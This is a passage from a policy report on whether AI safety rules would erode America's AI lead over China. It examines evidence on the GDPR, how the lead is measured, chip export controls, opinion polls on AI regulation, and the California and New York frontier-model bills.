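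The timing supports Bradford, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when the GDPR took effect. The size of the GDPR's effect also supports Bradford. According to Jia and colleagues, European venture capital funds have raised about $794 billion less than American ones since 2013, or roughly $65 billion to $70 billion less a year. The $1.6 billion a year in American investment that Europe may have lost because of the GDPR is 2 to 3 percent of that annual gap. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because one is money raised by funds and the other is money they invested, but the law would have to be many times more harmful than the study found to explain most of the gap.

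Critics reply that digital rules made a weak position worse. Silicon Continent, a publication on the European economy, argues that the GDPR does the technology sector more harm than good. It cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, but Draghi blames both weak venture funding and the regulatory burden on young companies. The two causes can reinforce each other. Because Europe has little venture capital of its own, its start-ups depend on American investors, whom the GDPR most clearly deterred.

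Bradford also argues that the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restrains the largest online platforms, could encourage innovation by giving newcomers a better chance. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, disputes this in *Study Finds Europe’s Digital Regulation Targeting the U.S. Didn’t Help Europe Gain* (2026), using data on 2,276 European start-ups that were sold, went public or closed between 2015 and 2024. But the law's main duties began only in March 2024, so the data could hardly have shown a benefit yet.

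Even if Bradford is right, regulation in general isn't necessarily harmless. Bankruptcy, immigration and labour laws are regulation too, and the French study found that labour rules reduce innovation. Bradford's argument is a good reason to doubt that repealing digital rules would make Europe competitive, but it is less useful for predicting what a new rule would do in the United States, which already has deep capital markets and many AI companies.

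### Which rules cause drag

Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do harm by slowing innovation but argues that well-designed ones need not. The evidence partly supports this. It shows that rules don't always cripple an industry, but most of the cases in which regulation seems to help involve making an existing process easier. Abiri's evidence on AI itself is thin. The investor survey was about digital assets. IBM reported that data standards cut the time needed to approve outside data by 58 percent, but it was describing its own governance programme, which no law required. How much an AI rule is likely to slow innovation depends on four of its features.

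Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a study of 61 countries in which companies that depended heavily on European markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology companies lost more, while large providers of IT services had no significant loss. Paperwork alone is therefore unlikely to slow the richest AI developers, but it could leave fewer companies able to compete with them.

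Uncertainty about regulation discourages investment more consistently than regulation itself does, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's review of the research. A company that can't tell what a rule will require has a reason to wait, particularly if it couldn't recover its investment later. They add that President Trump's order against state AI laws may cause the same problem, because companies no longer know which laws will survive. Uncertainty especially affects new kinds of product. The first medical device of its kind spends about a third longer in American review than later ones, although clear guidance shortens the delay. A frontier model will often be the first of its kind in some respect, so to limit such delays regulators would need to publish their tests before companies submit it.

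Waiting time matters most when rivals are close. David Sacks estimates that the United States leads China in AI by six to nine months. A drug-style review of 9.9 months would last longer than that lead. A one-month review with a firm deadline would use up a ninth to a sixth of it, and would delay only the model's release.

A rule can also set a goal or prescribe a method. The Smart Prosperity Institute, a Canadian research group, contrasts rigid environmental rules with market-based ones, such as a price on pollution, which let each company choose how to cut emissions. The same reasoning favours requiring developers to protect their AI models from theft over listing the security software they must use, because the list would soon be out of date. But a goal can be vague. The GDPR set broad principles that courts had yet to interpret, and Jia and colleagues think this uncertainty helped drive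 investors away. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Until there are reliable tests for the dangers that matter, a rule that sets only a goal may leave companies unsure how to comply, and one that prescribes a method may require work that does little for safety.

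## How large the American lead over China is and how fast it can be lost

David Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months. Other estimates during 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months. The estimates differ partly because the models changed during the year, and partly because votes, test scores and months measure different things.

### Votes, scores and months

Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and models gain and lose points like chess players. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. People often quote the lead as 2.7 percent,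 but that figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6 percent without any change in the models.

An earlier edition of the AI Index showed the gap falling from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, which Abiri treats as evidence that leads don't last. The 2026 edition puts the February 2025 gap at 0.4 percent, possibly because it uses ratings adjusted for the style of the answers. By either figure, the gap has since widened. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can climb the Arena ranking by privately testing versions of a model or by training on Arena's data.

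The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, found a more substantial gap when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other American models in April. These are some of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
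| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The models look almost equal in mathematics, where both are near full marks, and far apart on the last three tests. To combine the results, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

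1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the values that best fit all the scores. On CAISI's published scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI puts the lag at eight months because V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag looked closer to two months. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than one based on DeepSeek's chosen tests, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. But CAISI counts five subjects equally, and it tested V4 on two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, with only one test each.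 V4 did badly on both, so giving them less weight would probably shorten the estimated lag.

Turning scores into months also requires choosing a reference point. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can count from the American model just above the Chinese one, the American model just below it, or a smooth line fitted to all the American models.

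The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. In the first five months of 2026, it found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Either the best models improved unusually fast in early 2026, or a few large jumps make the gap look shorter in months than in points.

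According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

### The Chinese releases of summer 2026

In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's test of front-end coding. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first at automating routine work in business software.

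Estimates of the remaining gap varied widely. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put it at three to five months, down from six to nine months. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and most likely six, and suspected that K3 did better on tests than in practical use. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks. The article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up.

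Kimi K3 clearly trailed the best American models in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The American lead could therefore look comfortable to a government worried about cyberattacks in the same month that a buyer of coding software saw almost no lead.

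### Hidden models, adoption and computing power

All these comparisons depend on which American models count. According to the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, the gap in spring 2026 was under two months without Anthropic's Mythos, and about six months counting Mythos from February, when Anthropic already had it internally. CAISI tested the restricted Mythos Preview alongside GLM-5.2. In developing software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent, so leaving out Mythos would have considerably understated the American lead.

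Whether to count an unreleased model when measuring the lead depends on the purpose. Foreign customers can only buy what is on sale. But if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, the lead should be measured by the best model a company's own researchers can use, and a rule about public release affects them much less.

A country with the most capable models can also trail in how widely its models are used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. But capability alone doesn't attract users. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was a strong model, yet CAISI found that people downloaded it only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1.

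The American lead in private investment is much larger than the lead in test scores. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. That is a ratio of 23 to 1, up from about 12 to 1 in 2024, but it excludes Chinese state funds. Money buys computing power, which a country needs to run experiments and serve millions of customers as well as to train models. Two countries can therefore have models of similar quality but differ widely in what they can do with them.

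### What opens and closes the gap

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a Chinese model catching up. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. In February 2025, R1 trailed the best American model on Arena by only 5 points, though on Epoch AI's index it was about 3 points behind OpenAI's o1, or about three months of progress at the usual pace. Interconnects attributes R1 to a quick change of direction by DeepSeek, and K3 to steady work on data, algorithms and scale.

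DeepSeek also published R1's weights and training method, which American companies could then use, so openness can help the leader as well as the follower. But the leading companies now disclose less about their strongest models, so rivals can learn less from what they publish.

A follower can learn even from a secretive leader by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on such copying. As a general explanation, this is probably too strong, since a company can't reach first place in a test by copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier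 US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refuse to give the answers Moonshot would need.

The number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web (2026). If that continues, it could also erode the American lead, though more slowly, whatever happens to chips or safety law. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, American companies are using AI to build their next models faster, which helps the United States stay ahead.

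### How much a one-month rule would cost

Safety regulation can explain very little of this history. Between January 2024 and February 2025, when the Arena gap nearly closed, no American law required a company to get approval before releasing a model. Chinese companies had to pass a security assessment and still gained ground.

A future rule could still matter. If pre-release testing delayed every American model by one month, it would use up the following share of each measured lead:

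| Estimate | Lead | Share used by a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 months | 13% |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | 14% |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | 17% |
| Interconnects on Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months | 20% to 33% |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce on Kimi K3 | A couple of weeks | All of it |

A month of progress corresponds to about 1.2 points on Epoch AI's index. A difference that small can't be measured reliably for a single model, because the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 spans more than 8 points.

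The loss also wouldn't grow with each release. If a company finishes models in January and July and has to release them in February and August, its public lead is one month shorter both times, because it keeps training the next model during the tests. A rule that slowed development itself by 10 percent would instead shorten the lead by another 1.2 months every year, and a seven-month lead would disappear in just under six years if Chinese developers kept their pace.

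Delaying the release of an American model for testing could also slow Chinese companies, because they can't distil the model until they have access to it. A month of testing is therefore likely to reduce the American lead by less than a month, at least for as long as distillation remains important.

### Chip export controls

One large body of American regulation is designed specifically to hold China back. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. A year later, BIS added more types of equipment and extended the licence requirements to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

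For about three years, BIS presumed that it would refuse license applications to export advanced chips to China. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers must have the chips tested by an outside laboratory in the United States and show that American customers have enough supply. They can export no more than half as much total processing power as they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

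Chinese companies also looked for chips outside China. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that some had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader rule on worldwide chip sales, which left some sellers unsure what still applied. A year later, BIS said that since 2023 companies headquartered in China had needed a licence wherever they operated. But it let data centres that had already received such chips keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

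Renting chips was simpler still, because a company in Beijing could train a model over the internet in a foreign data centre without importing anything. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

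Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). The company expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those providers entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A six-month delay would be six times as long as the delay from the hypothetical testing rule. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

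These forecasts were made within about a week of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off. The delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is firmer evidence, but of the effect of defences against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and one source attributes the delay partly to better American defences. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In Gan's model, too, slowing the spread of discoveries gave the leader more time than slowing the growth of the follower's computing power.

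Chinese developers have adapted to scarce chips by using them more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only 5 points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation may have helped Moonshot, but even a much smaller ratio would be striking. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says it matches models three or four times its size. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the same engineers might have closed the gap completely with more chips.

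American firms bear part of the cost. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* says the old policy blocked billions of dollars in chip sales, a vague figure from a company in the industry. Chipmakers lose revenue that could fund research, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers. But some American companies may benefit from the November rule. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Within a few weeks, the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, to $7.19 an hour.

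Export controls cost American companies money, and their supporters accept this because they expect a longer lead over China in return. So they can't object to safety rules simply because those rules also cost American companies money. They have to compare what each kind of rule costs with what it achieves.

### Two readings of a short lead

Abiri concludes that a lead measured in months is not worth giving up safeguards for. Those who share Sacks's worry draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They reason that a country two years ahead can be cautious for a few months and stay ahead, but one four months ahead might lose its lead through a single badly designed rule.

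Abiri is right that individual advances don't stay exclusive for long. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies have matched each American level of capability within 14 months, and usually much sooner. But the American lead lasted throughout those three years because American companies kept advancing. The first premise of the race argument is therefore fairly well supported if it means that the leader can stay ahead by continuing to advance, but false if it means that a country can keep its lead without doing so.

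In that second sense, removing a one-month testing rule would add about a month to the public lead, and the gain could last for years, but it would not make a short lead decisive. The worry about a thin lead is more persuasive for rules that slow development every year, or for a period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. thezvi thinks the lead has shrunk in months but that each month now contains more progress. If so, a month's delay in training could soon mean losing much more than 1.2 points.

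## What the public, companies and experts say in surveys

People's values partly determine how much of a lead over China is worth giving up for safety, so test scores can't settle the question. Polls can measure those values, at least roughly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more AI regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. But people can easily favor more regulation when a question mentions no drawbacks, so polls that make them choose between safety rules and faster development are more useful.

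### Safety rules or faster development

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank concerned with keeping America ahead in technology and had no obvious interest in this result.

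Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on a September poll of 1,202 adults, of whom 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9 percent opposed it.

Neither question specified how much slower development would be, or what people would lose because of the delay. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 89 percent support for independent review of the most powerful systems, in response to a question that didn't mention a slowdown. The questions differ in other ways, but the similar results suggest that people hardly see an unspecified slowdown as a drawback. A voter who accepts "slower" might still object to waiting an extra year for a medical tool. Navigator Research also found that Americans consider AI less urgent than inflation and the economy,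 so a preference for rules may not decide many votes.

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup poll, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, found a similar total of 77 percent, made up of 43 percent who called American leadership extremely or very important and 34 percent who called it somewhat important.

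When people rate each goal separately, they put AI safety above AI leadership. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel by random sampling, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. Many of the coalition's members fear losing work to AI, so the AP-NORC result deserves more weight.

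### Whether mentioning China changes the answer

There doesn't seem to be a sound published experiment on how much the rivalry with China changes support for American AI rules. Such an experiment would ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about a rule, mention China to only one group, and compare their answers.

Two experiments tested how messages about an arms race or technological threats affect people's attitudes, but neither measured support for regulating AI at home. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early study, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an arms race. Most of the messages barely changed people's preferences, though one made them less willing to support investment in military AI. Cheng (2026) describes an experiment in which nationalist warnings about technological threats made people feel less positive about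 a foreign AI system.

The largest documented shift in opinion comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. At first, 66 percent preferred limits on AI development and 19 percent wanted Americans to develop it as quickly as possible. The pollsters then told voters that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk and whether they trusted the party to keep to an international agreement. When the pollsters repeated the original question, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for speed rose to 33 percent.

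Everyone in that poll was asked the same questions about China, so the poll had no control group. Some people may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollsters were testing, or because they were asked twice. Limits still led by 17 points after questions that presented only the danger of slowing down.

Two Fox News polls found similar support for caution on AI, whether or not the answer options mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, about eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Five months later, Fox asked 1,002 voters whether regulation should give priority to the public interest or to innovation, with no mention of a rival in either option. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards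 ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80 percent chose the public interest and 19 percent chose innovation.

The age gap reversed between the two questions, however. Voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose caution when the alternative was staying ahead of China, but less likely to choose protection when the alternative was innovation, by 66 percent to 88. In the Pew survey, 56 percent of Americans aged 65 and over called leading in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Mentioning China may therefore affect some voters in ways the totals don't show, although the two questions differ in too many ways to be sure.

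Some pollsters put the race argument directly to respondents. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority chose stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. But many Americans don't think America is ahead. In the Pew survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought America was, although most tests of the best models show America ahead. Voters who think China is already ahead would see little to lose in choosing stricter rules.

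People can also find the race argument convincing and still want rules. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults. They received a briefing and the strongest arguments from both sides, all checked by experts from each side. The arguments against regulating AI that makes decisions about people's lives, including that caution would hurt innovation, each convinced 59 to 69 percent of respondents. Yet 79 percent wanted such systems to pass a government test before use.

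The same survey covered a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control. Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that restraint could give America's enemies an advantage, but 74 percent supported it. This is better evidence than a question that mentions China in a single sentence, though the treaty would bind other countries too.

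### How much the wording matters

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls on the pace of AI:

| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% |
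| Quinnipiac University, September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polls taken within about a week of each other both asked about stopping or slowing down, but their results differ by 22 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to slow down and implied the slowdown would be temporary, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

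The alternative a question offers can matter even more. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell to 21 percent. Only the two figures together show that most of these voters wanted rules and would accept a ban if they couldn't have them.

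That survey also found that 78 percent preferred mandatory standards and 8 percent preferred no regulation. The question described standards that would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, which are goals few people would oppose. A smaller share, 59 percent, supported national-security testing on its own.

Polls on preemption appear to contradict each other for a similar reason. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology industry group TechNet, 71 percent of 1,978 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI, and 29 percent preferred 50 states with their own policies. Support for the national policy rose to 75 percent after a series of statements about China, start-ups and conflicting state laws.

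The AI Policy Institute instead asked what states should be allowed to do. Sixteen percent would bar them from regulating AI, 50 percent would let them act until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation. These results are compatible because a voter can want one national law and also want states to act until it exists, a choice TechNet's question didn't offer.

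### Who should make and enforce the rules

Americans agree more on whether AI should be supervised than on who should do it. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 to choose one regulator, 28 percent picked the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Although the industry narrowly led, 74 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, 62 percent preferred standards led by government and 24 percent preferred standards led by companies.

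Gallup found that 72 percent of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do so and 37 percent wanted the companies themselves to do so.

People agree less about rules that other countries would share. Voters in Fox's May 2026 poll split 51 to 49 on whether America should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries or act independently. In the New Majority poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. But people who distrust China don't always oppose an agreement. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes conservative men who feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is consistent with that worry. These were small tests of campaign messages, so they can't show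 how common the view is.

### Public opinion in China and elsewhere

The best comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. A proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

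Across all seven countries, putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The effect was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was also positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the survey does not establish whether Chinese people on average prefer safety to innovation. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference.

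The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, and none mentioned a rival. The results therefore show how people want governments to regulate uses of AI, which may differ from their views on limits on training frontier models.

Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation in general, although people in China are also unusually optimistic about AI. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Asterisk cautions that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI partly because they fear being left behind. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

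Survey results in China also depend on how the question is worded. In an older poll that the Jamestown Foundation cites, 27 percent supported a six-month pause in AI development, but 91 percent supported a mandatory safety framework. As in America, many people who want rules don't want development to stop.

### Experts and officials

There is less evidence on what experts want. The surveys Gan cites measure how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent could favour either a pause or faster development to beat a less careful rival.

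Lundgren and Tallberg compared the general public with people who had high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs. The second group also put safety ahead of innovation, but less strongly than the public did, and more strongly preferred government to company control. Its members aren't necessarily AI experts, but they have more influence on policy than most people, so their weaker preference for safety might help explain why governments give innovation more weight than the public does.

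Most American local officials also supported government oversight of AI in surveys from 2022 and 2023. Support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two years, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials felt unprepared to make decisions about AI.

### What companies report

Companies know more than voters about the work a rule creates, but they also have more reason to exaggerate it. In October 2025, the App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, published surveys of European and American firms. According to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), nearly 60 percent of the European companies and 44 percent of the American ones had delayed product development because of regulation. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60 percent had not.

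The United States had no broad federal AI law, yet almost half of its small firms reported delays, so a large part of the European figure probably reflects privacy law and other rules that predate the AI Act. The difference between the two groups is about 16 percentage points, and even that may partly reflect different products or customers. Semafor's account gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

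The survey also counts a delay of one week the same as a delay of one year. For the race argument, the length of a delay matters much more than the number of companies affected, and delays at small app developers are a poor guide to how long a rule would delay a frontier lab. Removed features are also hard to interpret, because some may have been useful products while others may have handled personal data in exactly the way the rules were meant to prevent.

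## How the race argument shaped law-making in the United States

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would accept slower AI development for safety rules, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The race argument is one possible reason. Case reports, which follow a single bill or order from draft to outcome, can show who used the argument and what changed in the text afterwards, but not prove that the argument caused the change, because company lobbying, state politics and public opinion could often have influenced the same text.

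The kind of change lawmakers make is a clue to their motives. Lawmakers who fear losing to China should want to free the largest labs from rules that slow development. Those who exempt small companies instead are probably worried about start-ups. If both supporters and opponents of a federal law want to beat China, their dispute is probably about the powers of the states.

### Bills in California and New York

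SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

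OpenAI opposed the bill with a version of the race argument. It wrote to Wiener that frontier AI mattered so much for American competitiveness and national security that the federal government should regulate it. Anthropic asked for amendments, and legislators made several of them, dropping a planned agency and limiting the state's power to sue before harm occurred.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024. He didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill didn't cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not people used a model in a risky setting. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor could want to protect that industry from competition with other states as much as with a foreign rival, so the veto is weak evidence that the race argument had influence.

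A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025.

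| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

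Both states dropped the limit on releasing models but kept the disclosure requirements. Concern about the race with China could explain this, since publishing a safety plan hardly delays a model, but so could companies' concern about lawsuits. The two motives are especially hard to separate in New York, where Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, said that the RAISE Act threatened American competitiveness and national security while it campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

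### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back against China.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter against it from 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats. Seventeen Republican governors also objected. The legislators and governors wanted to keep their power to protect children, consumers and, in Tennessee's case, musicians whose voices AI can copy.

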